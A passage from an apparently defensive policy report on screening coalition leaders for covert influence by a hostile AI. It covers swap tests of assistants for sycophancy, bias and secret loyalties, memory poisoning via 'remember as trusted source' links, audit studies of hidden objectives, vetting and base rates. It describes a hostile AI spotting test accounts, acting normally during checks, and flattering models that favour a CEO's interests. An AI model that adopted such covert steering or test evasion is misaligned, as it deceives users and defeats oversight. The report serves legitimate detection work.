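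If the hostile AI has written most of what anyone can find on a subject, the leader, the other leaders and whoever uses the new account will all see much the same thing, and comparing what they see will reveal nothing wrong. Only the visits to branches, older printed material or an expert with first-hand knowledge could then reveal the problem.

The AI may also recognise a test account, since a new account with no friends and a sudden interest in coalition politics is easy to spot. It could show that account the same slanted material as the leader, or return the leader's feed to normal until the test ended. Investigators can make this harder by collecting copies for some weeks before opening any test account, and by asking long-standing members to show them their screens for ten minutes. Neither precaution would help if the AI treated every account near the leader as a possible test.

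False alarms are likely too, because commercial platforms tailor each user's feed. In the algorithmic feeds that Gauthier and colleagues saved, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw and 54.2% of those that Republicans and independents saw. A leader's feed will therefore differ from a new account's even if no one has interfered with it. Comparing the feeds of leaders with similar politics and habits, and only on subjects where the hostile AI has something to gain, is more informative.

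Platforms can also change their ranking without telling anyone. If a leader's feed suddenly shifts, the investigator should check the same day whether other people's feeds shifted too. If only the leader's did, the cause may still be a few new accounts the leader followed or a video they watched to the end.

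## Testing the AI assistants a leader uses

If an AI assistant leaves an option out of its answer, the omission may come from the web pages it found or from the assistant itself. Investigators need to test the assistant separately, even when the leader uses it sensibly and could manage without it. They can run tests on it that they couldn't run on a human adviser, such as asking the same question a hundred times with one name changed.

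### Four faults

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means an assistant shifts its answers towards what the user seems to want. Bias from training makes it favour certain positions or sources whoever is asking. Outside tampering means someone has altered the pages the assistant reads or the notes it stores about the user. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* counts a hidden preference for one principal as a secret loyalty only if someone caused it intentionally.

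| Fault | Whom the answers favour | What to change in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Whoever is asking | The asker's role or stated view |
| Bias from training | The same positions or sources every time | The position, or the source of an argument |
| Outside tampering | Whoever planted the material | The account, with stored memory and web search on or off |
| Secret loyalty | One hidden principal | The party that would benefit |

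An assistant that praises a settlement to a leader who wants one may be flattering the leader or serving the hostile AI. The investigator can start to tell which by asking the assistant again while posing as someone who opposes the settlement.

Bias can arise without anyone planting it. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* points out that news organisations increasingly block the software that collects text for AI models, while some campaign websites still allow it. Models then take in campaign claims as if they were neutral information.

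*AI Integrity*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers ideological bias fairly easy to detect with standard tests. It judged that models could not yet carry out the most sophisticated kind of secret loyalty, in which a model looks for its own opportunities to help its principal. Models have improved quickly since then, so a coalition shouldn't count on that judgement.

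In the only public case of something similar, users found in July 2025 that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted the stated views of the company's founder, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this. Someone who saw only the answers could not have told whether xAI intended it.

### Establishing what each assistant is

Declarations by the leader and staff provide a first list of assistants, but it will probably be incomplete. AlgorithmWatch cites research finding that undocumented use of AI by officials is already widespread, and people also forget the AI features in their email, search engine and meeting software. An investigator can find some of these by sitting beside an aide for an hour while the aide prepares an ordinary briefing.

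The investigator needs to know who made the model behind each assistant and which version it is. The assistant's name may not reveal this. Switzerland's GovGPT runs on Meta's LLaMA, and Britain's Redbox passed questions to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two leaders with differently named assistants may therefore be consulting the same model.

The investigator should also get a printed copy of the assistant's standing instructions, which its administrator writes and the user may never see. Small differences in them can matter. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight models from different makers on how much a fictional company should spend on projects such as a research programme. In some versions, the company was about to miss the profit target that would earn its chief executive a $250,000 bonus, and cutting the spending would close the gap. Two sentences told the model whether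 it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every model also had instructions to be objective.

When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive increased the share of the budget they proposed cutting by 8.1 percentage points, while those that reported to the auditor increased it by 4.3 points. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065), but the evidence was stronger when So and Imas compared the chief executive's models with the board's and the auditor's together (p = 0.027). The models showed no such effect on a purchase that could not affect the bonus.

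The effect was modest and varied by model. Five of the eight recommended significantly deeper cuts for a chief executive whose bonus was at stake, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and o4-mini did not. All eight models are now old, and So and Imas did not choose them at random. But nobody had told the models to favour the chief executive, and a coalition would worry about an adviser who did so unprompted.

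When So and Imas gave four of the models a more specific instruction, that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation, the effect fell from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general request to disclose conflicts worked less reliably, and asking the models to consider all stakeholders barely helped. A coalition could list a leader's known interests, such as re-election or funding for the leader's institute, in the assistant's instructions and tell it to disregard them.

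Stored memory is the easiest part of an assistant for an outsider to reach. Many assistants keep notes about their users and apply them in later conversations. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes links that open an assistant with a question already typed in and an instruction to remember a certain company as a trusted source. Many of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses rather than hackers. The attempts didn't work on every assistant, and some have since stopped working. A hostile AI could use the same method to make a leader's assistant recommend an economist the AI had invented.

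The investigator should open the assistant's memory settings with the leader, photograph the list of saved notes and ask about any that the leader doesn't recognise. Microsoft recommends deleting suspicious notes, but the investigator should copy them first, because they may show where the tampering came from. The investigator may also find the original message by searching the leader's email for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The investigator can then ask the same questions with memory and web search switched off. If the slant disappears, the model itself is probably not the cause.

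### Swap tests

AlgorithmWatch asked a model to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU. Both offices said they wanted to be evidence-based and asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model wrote to Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and to Merz's office that it favoured caution, in both cases with "medium confidence". AlgorithmWatch says that similar changes had no such effect in some of its other tests.

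The emails differed in the opinions they stated as well as the party they named. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation, while Merz's said it worried about the burden on companies. The model may therefore have responded to the opinions rather than the party. To find out which detail matters, an investigator should change only the party's name in one version and only the opinion in another.

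AlgorithmWatch also asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, an argument that Switzerland should reconsider nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 when the prompt attributed it to an economic institute at ETH Zurich, a leading university, but the same argument, word for word, scored 0.58 when the prompt attributed it to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's response described it as "highly implausible" that the foundation would say such a thing. But people who argue against their own side often have unusually good reasons. An assistant that marks them down could hide a warning the leader badly needs, such as one from a longtime supporter of a settlement who thinks the proposed terms are a trap.

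Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, identifies a weakness in exploratory tests of this kind: the model usually rated the versions one after another in a single conversation, so it could compare them. Loi then ran a larger study that obtained each rating in a separate conversation, and he published its design in advance. Six AI systems gave a total of 2,976 ratings of six arguments.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave one national-security argument an average score of 0.36 when it supposedly came from the anti-war group CODEPINK, and 0.64 when it supposedly came from the College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored 0.74 and 0.72 under the same two names. The effect of the name depended on what the argument said, so the model had no fixed preference between the groups. GPT-4o showed much smaller effects on every pair Loi tested. An investigator should therefore use at least two opposing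 arguments for each pair of sources, and shouldn't assume a result from one model holds for another.

The choice of test topics matters as much. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, collected 192,000 ratings from four models. When statements were attributed to "a person from China", DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, agreed with them about 6% less across all 24 topics, but about 24% less on international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. A coalition that tested its assistants only on school meals and parking might miss a bias like this, so it should concentrate on decisions in which the hostile AI has a stake.

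Suppose an investigator tests the assistant that drafts a leader's options before each vote. She takes a past question about whether to accept a settlement offer and asks it 20 times as a leader who hopes to accept, then 20 times as one who hopes to refuse. She starts a new conversation each time, with memory switched off. The assistant recommends accepting 14 times when the leader hopes to accept and 6 times when the leader hopes to refuse. If the leader's hopes made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about one time in 40. But if she makes 40 such comparisons, she should expect about one gap this large by chance, so she repeats the test with new questions before concluding that the assistant shifts its recommendations toward what its user hopes to hear.

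She looks for a secret loyalty by keeping the asker the same and changing who made the offer. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends testing a list of possible principals against matched controls. Here, the list would include the hostile AI, its owner and any company known to work for it, and each control would be a similar organisation with no such connection. If the assistant consistently finds fewer risks in a contract with the hostile AI's owner than in the same contract with a control, the panel has reason to investigate.

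A coalition facing a hostile AI at least has a suspect when it tests a leader's assistant for secret loyalties. That matters because *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that questioning secretly loyal models from outside revealed almost nothing unless the auditors knew whom the model served. But the hostile AI could have the assistant favour a front that nobody has connected with it, such as the foundation that funds a leader's institute.

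### Why knowing about the slant isn't enough

Even an experienced politician who knows that chatbots flatter people may not be able to correct for it fully. Egorov and Sonin (2026) examine this with a mathematical model in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The AI in their model has more information than the user about some fact that matters to a decision. Its objective is both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can filter out the predictable part, but they still learn less because the AI's answers follow the facts less closely.

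An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the true chance that a settlement will hold is either 40% or 80%. If an assistant always adds ten points, it reports 50% or 90%, and a leader who knows this can subtract ten. Another assistant reports about 65% when the true chance is 40% and about 75% when it is 80%, and its answers vary by ten points from day to day. A leader who hears 70% from this assistant can't tell which chance is the true one, however well they understand its biases.

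In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who underestimate the tilt do worse because they mistake the assistant's accommodation for information. The distortion matters most when what people want differs from what they believe, as with a leader who wants a settlement but doubts it will hold. The model also suggests a better swap test. The investigator can vary the leader's stated wishes and beliefs separately, creating four versions of each question, and use the answers to estimate how closely the assistant follows the facts. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how large the effect is in any actual assistant.

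### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose an assistant gives a bad answer to a share *p* of prompts. The chance that *n* prompts in a row all get good answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. If a test of *n* prompts finds no bad answers, the investigator can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is below about 3/*n*, but not that it is zero.

The table applies this to a leader who asks 40 questions a day on 250 working days, or 10,000 questions a year.

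| Prompts tested without a fault | Highest fault rate still plausible | Bad answers a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Testers need to run about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that appears in one prompt in 10,000. Even one bad answer a year could do harm if it concerned something important, such as a settlement.

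The arithmetic works only if the test prompts resemble the leader's real ones, so the investigator should draw them at random from the leader's saved conversations, with the leader's permission. The investigator should also word each important question in several ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmless rewording of a prompt can change how often a model fails, so a result for one prompt doesn't show how the model behaves in general. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) traced one effect on models' moral judgements to the word "your" in a phrase that attributed an opinion to the model.

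Random sampling is inefficient if the investigator has a good idea where to look. Suppose one in 200 of a leader's questions concerns negotiations with the hostile AI, and the assistant slants half of its answers to those. The overall fault rate is one in 400, so a random sample would need about 1,200 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least one slanted answer. If the investigator asks only about the negotiations, five prompts give a 97% chance. Using both random and targeted prompts is sensible, because the investigator may be wrong about where the fault is.

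*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict rare failures from a small test. The method estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a failure, then uses the highest estimates to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many prompts. A coalition would need a specialist to do this, and the method only predicts failures that testers already know how to recognise.

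Recognising a slanted answer is the harder problem. A recipe for a poison is obviously a failure, but a slanted answer may look reasonable until somebody compares it with another answer. Software can send 30,000 prompts overnight, but a person who reads one answer a minute would need 500 hours to read the results. Another AI model could do most of the reading, but it may share the assistant's bias. In tests by Germani and Spitale, models from different makers agreed with one another's statements more than 90% of the time when they weren't told the source. People should therefore read a random sample of the answers themselves, including some that the reviewing model passed.

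### Access to the model itself

Investigators can learn more if they can examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer) and its training data (the text it learned from). The best-known evidence for this comes from a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high marks from the system that grades a model's answers without doing what the graders want.

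*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four auditing teams succeeded. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that auditors succeeded only when they had access to the weights and training data. The team that could only question the model failed, and most outside auditors also have no other access.

Four teams are too few to prove much. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the overall result can't show which of the two a coalition should ask for first.

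Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing methods on a much larger scale, using 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator used only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. It worked from outside the model, but it needed more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window allows.

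Tools that read a model's internal activity helped less than the Marks study might suggest. On the easiest models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the hardest they lowered it by almost four percentage points. They could still help in individual cases. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 attempts, while one tool for reading internal activity raised this to eight and another to 14. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, so the results don't show whether that data made the difference in 2025.

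One tool that was supposed to make the models more honest reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%. It often made the models admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then wasted time on. A coalition therefore learns very little by persuading an assistant to "confess" to working for the hostile AI. Every model in the tests had a planted behaviour, so the tests also don't show how often an investigator would accuse a sound model.

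Makers of commercial assistants rarely let customers examine the weights, and a small coalition has little power to make them. It could instead choose a model whose weights anyone can download, as Switzerland did for GovGPT, although the training data for such models is usually private. It could also pay an auditor who already has access to the weights, and ask the maker for records of where the training data came from and who could change the model.

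The testers should be independent of both the assistant's maker and the leader's office. The Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar argument about the US government. It says federal agencies have good reason to look for models that serve a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to the president they work for, so Congress should set up its own evaluator. In a coalition, the leader's office might search eagerly for loyalty to the hostile AI but overlook an assistant that always supports the leader.

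### Testing again after updates

A clean result applies only to the version the investigator tested. *Beyond Sycophancy* found that framing an opinion differently, or attributing it to someone else, had much less effect on five newer models than on older ones. An update can therefore remove a fault, but it could also introduce one. Graves (2026), in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, compares retesting with the periodic reinvestigation of officials who hold security clearances.

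The coalition should repeat the tests whenever the maker releases a new version, somebody changes the standing instructions, or the assistant gains access to something new, such as the leader's email. It could run 300 prompts and the most important swap tests before leaders use the new version, then finish the longer test over the following weeks. It should keep the old version until then if the maker allows it. The coalition should repeat some questions so that the results are comparable, and write new ones in case the old ones have leaked. Investigators can store the questions on paper between tests.

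Graves also asks what an intelligence agency should do if it discovers that a model has been distorting its analysis for six months. The maker can repair the model, but only the agency can work out which judgements to reopen. A coalition will need a record of which assistant and version contributed to each important decision. Leaders can include this in one line of the notes they keep for the oral defence. Without it, the council would have to reconsider either all of the leader's decisions from the affected period or none of them.

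### One assistant, several or none

A coalition that has tested its leaders' assistants can respond to the remaining risk in three ways.

| Response | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One shared assistant that the coalition has audited | It can afford thorough tests | A fault it misses affects every leader |
| Assistants from several makers | One compromised maker doesn't reach everyone | More to test, and the models share many biases |
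| No AI for certain decisions | No assistant can steer the decision directly | Slower work, and staff may use AI anyway |

With a shared assistant, the coalition has to pay for only one set of 30,000 prompts, and it controls the assistant's instructions and the timing of updates. A shared assistant would also give the hostile AI a single target. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that when many government offices use the same few models, the models' makers can gain power by nudging the answers slightly.

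*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI models from several makers. This protects well against a loyalty planted in one company's model, because the others are unlikely to serve the same principal. It protects less well against flattery and bias from training, which models from different makers often share. If the assistants disagree, the leader at least knows which question to take to a person.

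Making certain decisions without AI is the only response that doesn't depend on the tests having worked. It would be impractical for everyday business, but a council might make only ten or so decisions a year that the hostile AI would try very hard to influence. These would include whether to negotiate with it, what to concede, whom to remove from office and which assistants to approve.

A combination would suit most coalitions. Leaders could use the shared assistant for ordinary work, and their staff could put important questions to a model from a second maker in a separate conversation. For the few decisions on the list, leaders and staff would work from documents and conversations with people. The council should write the list in advance, because a leader with a vote the next morning can easily persuade themselves that the decision doesn't belong on it.

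## Watching for changes after a leader takes office

A check shows only how things stood when the investigators made it. A leader who passes in March may hire a new speechwriter in April or start exchanging messages with a helpful stranger, and a hostile AI that knows the timetable has good reason to wait until the screening is over. Declarations and financial checks happen only every six months, so a coalition also needs a way to notice changes in between.

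### Continuous vetting

According to MeriTalk's *DoD Personnel Now Receiving Continuous Security Vetting*, the US government's old system reinvestigated people with top-secret clearances every five years and those with secret clearances every ten. Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, got his top-secret clearance in June 2021. The FBI believes he was posting classified information in an online chat group as early as February 2022. On the old schedule, his next investigation would have come about four years after that.

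Continuous vetting replaces the periodic reinvestigation with automated record checks. DCSA, the agency that runs most US background investigations, says that software searches criminal, terrorism and financial databases and public records, and sends an alert when it finds something. Staff then assess whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing. If it is, investigators and adjudicators gather the facts, and an adjudicator decides whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the person's clearance. With a few exceptions, the agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026.

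The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, which tracks US vetting reform, includes the agency's own estimate that it now finds problem behaviour an average of three years earlier for high-risk positions and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. Each quarter, the checks produce about 1.13 new actionable alerts for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, a coalition with forty leaders would have about two alerts a year. But these alerts concern things like arrests and debts, and police and credit databases don't record a change of speechwriter.

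The government has struggled to keep up with its alerts. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* shows that the number of alerts waiting for an investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026. In its main report for the same quarter, the council rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" because planned improvements to continuous vetting were late.

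### Insider-threat programs

Insider-threat programs monitor how people behave at work. President Barack Obama's Executive Order 13587 required US agencies that handle classified information to have these programs. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011) reproduces the order.

The *National Insider Threat Policy* and its minimum standards set out what each program must contain. A central team collects information from the agency's security, personnel and computer departments, including foreign-contact reports, disciplinary files and print logs. Software monitors what people do on classified networks, and employees sign an agreement acknowledging the monitoring. Within 30 days of starting work, and every year after that, employees receive training in how to recognise warning signs. They must also have a secure way to report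 what they see. The team reviews all of this information as a whole and refers serious cases to investigators.

The policy covers people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so in principle it would include a leader who doesn't know anyone is steering them. But its definition of an employee excludes the president and vice-president. Agencies have also been slow to comply. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Department of Energy had not put all the required measures in place more than eight years after setting up its program.

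### The Teixeira leak

Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit, which gave him access to secret reports he had no need to read. *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), by the Inspector General of the Department of the Air Force, describes four occasions when people around him noticed something wrong. In the summer of 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on top-secret websites. In September, a colleague saw him writing on a sticky note while he read more intelligence. He was told to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had destroyed it. In October, he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that his superiors ordered him to stop his research. In January 2023, a colleague caught him viewing intelligence again.

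Jack Teixeira's unit wrote memos about the last three incidents but never gave them to security officials. Those officials heard only a much milder account after the fourth incident. The inspector general concluded that three people knew they had to report what they had seen and deliberately did not. Some feared that security officials might "overreact". If any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, and a court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"* reports that the Air National Guard took action against 15 people for dereliction of duty.

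The Air Force already had a central team for combining such signals, but the memos never left the unit. The unit, in turn, never received some negative information that Teixeira's background check had turned up.

Teixeira's supervisors kept quiet even though he was one of the most junior people in his unit. A leader's driver or diary secretary may find it harder to speak up, because they would be reporting their employer. A coalition should therefore let staff speak to its investigators without going through the leader's office. It should also tell them in advance that it will respond to a report with a conversation first, and that nobody will lose a post because of a single report.

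### How many alarms are false

Nobody appears to have published a false-alarm rate for continuous vetting or insider-threat programs. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a recent quarter and took 13 days on average to review them. It rated 92% as low-risk, 6% as medium-risk and 2% as high-risk. A low-risk alert isn't necessarily false, since it may correctly report a small debt. But unresolved alerts can harm people who have done nothing wrong. A representative of the contractor MANTECH told officials that such alerts had stopped some employees from moving to new positions.

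Some errors remain after a full investigation. Before the Pentagon can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, it must explain its case in a statement of reasons, which a separate legal office reviews. According to NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors, that office reviewed 1,024 statements in a year and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally inaccurate. The figure covers more than continuous vetting, and some of the errors were purely legal, but the rejections are a reason for a coalition to have someone outside the investigation check any serious accusation.

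A coalition can't simply borrow a tested threshold for when to investigate. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that does research for the US government, says it has yet to release evidence-based thresholds for reducing false positives. Setting the threshold too high also has drawbacks. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on an inspector general's review of US immigration staff. The department says it is "simply incorrect" that these employees held national security positions for years without appropriate vetting.

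### What to log about a leader

A coalition has little to gain from recording its leaders' keystrokes. Monitoring software may flag an employee who copies hundreds of files at midnight, but a leader reading a slanted memo looks like routine work. Office records are more useful, though the logs proposed below are new and untested.

| What to log | What would prompt a question | A possible innocent explanation |
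|---|---|---|
| Who drafts speeches, memos and voting options | A newcomer soon drafts most of the papers on one subject | The usual writer is on leave |
| Which sources the papers cite | A source that nobody used last year appears in a third of them | It published a good report |
| Which meetings the leader drops | The leader keeps cancelling on the same critics | The critics are rude |
| Which positions change without a stated reason | The leader votes against a long-held position and the decision record doesn't explain why | The leader explained it in private |

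Someone outside the leader's office should keep the logs, and the investigators can review them together once a month. The logs should cover only coalition business and leave out anything that requires guessing at a person's mood, since a leader may sound different for a month because a parent is dying. INSA, an American intelligence and security association, suggests that AI could flag changes in the tone of employees' messages, but also warns against treating every disengaged employee as a threat.

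### Why changing one's mind is not evidence

A regional leader might oppose a settlement with the hostile AI for six years, then change course over one spring. A new consultant starts drafting her speeches, and she begins citing an institute her colleagues have never heard of. She cancels three meetings with her oldest allies, then announces that she supports the settlement. These changes would appear as warning signs in all four logs, and investigators would expect this pattern if the AI had influenced her.

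The four signals would also be likely if she had honestly changed her mind. Perhaps she learned in February that the coalition's legal fund would run out by autumn, so she looked for people who had studied settlements and found the institute. Her old speechwriter may have refused to write in favour of a deal, so she hired the consultant. Her allies may have been so angry that meeting them had become pointless. The four signals would then have a single innocent cause, and together they would add much less to the case against her than their number suggests.

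The investigators should ask her what changed and find out where her reason came from. A fluent explanation isn't enough, because the analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues could explain choices that an AI had argued for. If she points to the fund's accounts, the investigators can check them with the treasurer. If the figures are right and she got them directly from the treasurer, the investigators have no reason to keep questioning her reversal, even if they think her conclusion is wrong, though they may still want to meet the consultant.

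A steered leader may also never change position, and a log that flags only reversals would miss this. If the hostile AI benefits from a long dispute, it only has to keep the leader from reconsidering, and Sharma and colleagues found that an assistant distorts beliefs mostly by agreeing with its user.

If changing position triggered an investigation, some leaders would go on defending positions they no longer believed in, and the coalition would become slower to correct its mistakes. Investigators could instead choose a few important decisions at random each quarter and ask for the reasons behind them, whether or not the leader had changed position. Executive Order 13587 forbids the bodies it created from trying to detect or deter lawful whistleblowing. A coalition could similarly forbid its investigators from recording a leader's criticism of the coalition or of the screening itself.

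### How many readings a small shift takes

Investigators might try to catch gradual steering by measuring a leader's position regularly. Each week, two people could read what the leader has said about the settlement and agree on a score from 0 (reject any deal) to 100 (accept the current offer). The scores will vary even if the leader's views don't, because the leader will sound more conciliatory to some audiences than to others. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of them fall within 5 points of the leader's average.

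To look for a shift, the investigators compare the average of *n* readings before a certain date with the average of *n* readings after it. They accept a 5% chance of seeing a shift where there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of readings they need in each period is about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation, *d* is the size of the shift, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

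| Size of the shift | Readings needed before, and again after | Length of each period at one reading a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | About 390 | 7½ years |
| 2 points | 98 | Nearly 2 years |
| 3 points | 44 | 10 months |
| 5 points | 16 | Nearly 4 months |

Detecting a 1-point shift would therefore take 15 years of weekly readings, longer than most leaders stay in office. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert argument moved people by about a point, though on a different scale. Daily readings would help less than they seem to, because what a leader says one day usually resembles what they said the day before. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily with time, investigators need about three times as many readings as they would if the readings were independent.

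A shift of one point would rarely change a vote, but a hostile AI could add to it over time. If it moved a leader by half a point a month, each quarter's average would differ from the previous quarter's by 1.5 points. Detecting that would take about 174 readings per quarter, and the investigators would have 13. Between the same quarter in two successive years, the difference would be 6 points, and 11 readings in each quarter would be enough to detect it. Investigators should therefore keep comparing new readings with an old baseline instead of replacing it every few months. Even a clear shift wouldn't show what caused it, since a year of bad news could also move an honest leader by 6 points.

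### If the AI reads the log or shaped the baseline

A hostile AI that can read the scores could reduce its influence whenever they neared the level that would make investigators act. It could also get an honest leader investigated by sending her material from a source it knows investigators distrust. Repairing a compromised system can take years. After a theft of US personnel records came to light in 2015, the government decided to build a new vetting system and planned to have it fully working in 2019. The Subcommittee on Government Operations' *Hearing Wrap Up* reports that officials now expect to finish it in 2027 or 2028.

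Keeping the logs on paper would protect the investigators' notes, but the AI could reconstruct much of the logs' other contents, because speeches are public and a person whose meeting was cancelled will tell others. The investigators can at least hide what they are focusing on, for example by drawing lots each month to decide which subjects to score and which leaders' papers to read closely.

An AI that was already steering the leader when monitoring began is harder to detect. If the retired engineer had been advising the deputy chief of staff for two years before anyone started a log, her memos would look consistent from the first log entry, and investigators might get an alert only if she stopped taking his advice.

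The coalition can try to reconstruct an older baseline from printed speeches, newspaper interviews and signed minutes from before the AI was active. If a leader would have scored 30 then but has scored about 55 since the log began, someone should ask what happened in between, though the leader may well have a good answer. A leader who entered politics last year has no older record, so the coalition would have to rely on checks that don't need one, such as asking to meet the leader's advisers.

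## Working out what a positive or negative result means

All the tests described so far will sometimes flag an honest leader and sometimes miss an influenced one. What a result means depends on how often the test makes each mistake and on the base rate, the share of people screened who are influenced. People tend to overlook the base rate, although it often matters more than the quality of the test.

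### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The standard example comes from the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the evidence on polygraphs for the US government. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily reactions while an examiner asks questions, and people who react strongly enough to the important questions fail. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and assumed a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. It compared a strict threshold, at which a fairly weak reaction counts as failing, with a lenient one.

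| Result | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

In a group of 10,000 employees that includes ten spies, 1,606 people fail at the strict threshold, and only one in 200 of them is a spy. At the lenient threshold, 41 fail and about one in 20 is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less than the 99.9% someone would get right by declaring all 10,000 loyal without testing anybody.

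Passing the lenient test barely lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245. Yet the National Research Council found that many security officials believed passing cleared a person of suspicion. The council thought that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, would probably have escaped detection even if he had taken three such tests in 15 years.

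An appendix published by the National Academies, the council's parent body, shows how much the base rate matters. At a threshold that catches one spy in five, screening produces 20 false alarms for each spy caught if one employee in 1,000 is a spy, two if one in 100 is, and almost none if half are.

The council concluded that agencies should not rely on polygraphs to screen employees, and that any agency that used them anyway should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. The US Energy Department later cut the number of employees its polygraph program covered from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false alarms, but a failed test is more likely to be correct only if spies are more common in the smaller group.

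### A coalition of 200

Suppose a coalition screens 200 leaders and aides, four of whom the hostile AI has influenced. The test flags 80% of influenced people and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it will flag 3.2 of the four influenced people and 19.6 of the other 196, so about 3 of the 23 people flagged will be influenced.

The general formula for the chance that a flagged person is influenced is

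*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the base rate, *s* is the share of influenced people the test flags, and *f* is the share of other people it flags. Here that is 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. Many people would guess 80%, because they confuse the chance that an influenced person fails with the chance that someone who fails is influenced. A leader who fails and protests that the test is probably wrong would be correct about the odds, though an influenced leader could say the same.

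The total number of flags is also weak evidence of how many people are influenced. If nobody in the coalition were influenced, the test would still flag about 20 people, and that number would often be four higher or lower by chance. A coalition that gets 23 flags therefore can't tell whether it has four influenced people or none.

About 177 people pass, and each of them has only about a one in 220 chance of being influenced. The results are less reassuring about the group as a whole, because the test has only a 41% chance of catching all four influenced people.

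### Adding a second test

The coalition can give the 23 people a second test. If it is as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first test's, about 2.6 influenced people and 2 uninfluenced people will fail both. The chance that someone who fails both is influenced rises to 57%. But an average of 1.4 of the four influenced people now go undetected, up from 0.8.

In practice, two tests often make the same mistakes. Suppose the second test wrongly flags about 10% of all uninfluenced people, but half of the uninfluenced people whom the first test flagged. Suppose it also flags 90% of the influenced people whom the first test flagged.

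| Second test | People who fail every test they take | Influenced people among them | Chance that one of these people is influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Independent of the first | 4.5 | 2.6 | 57% |
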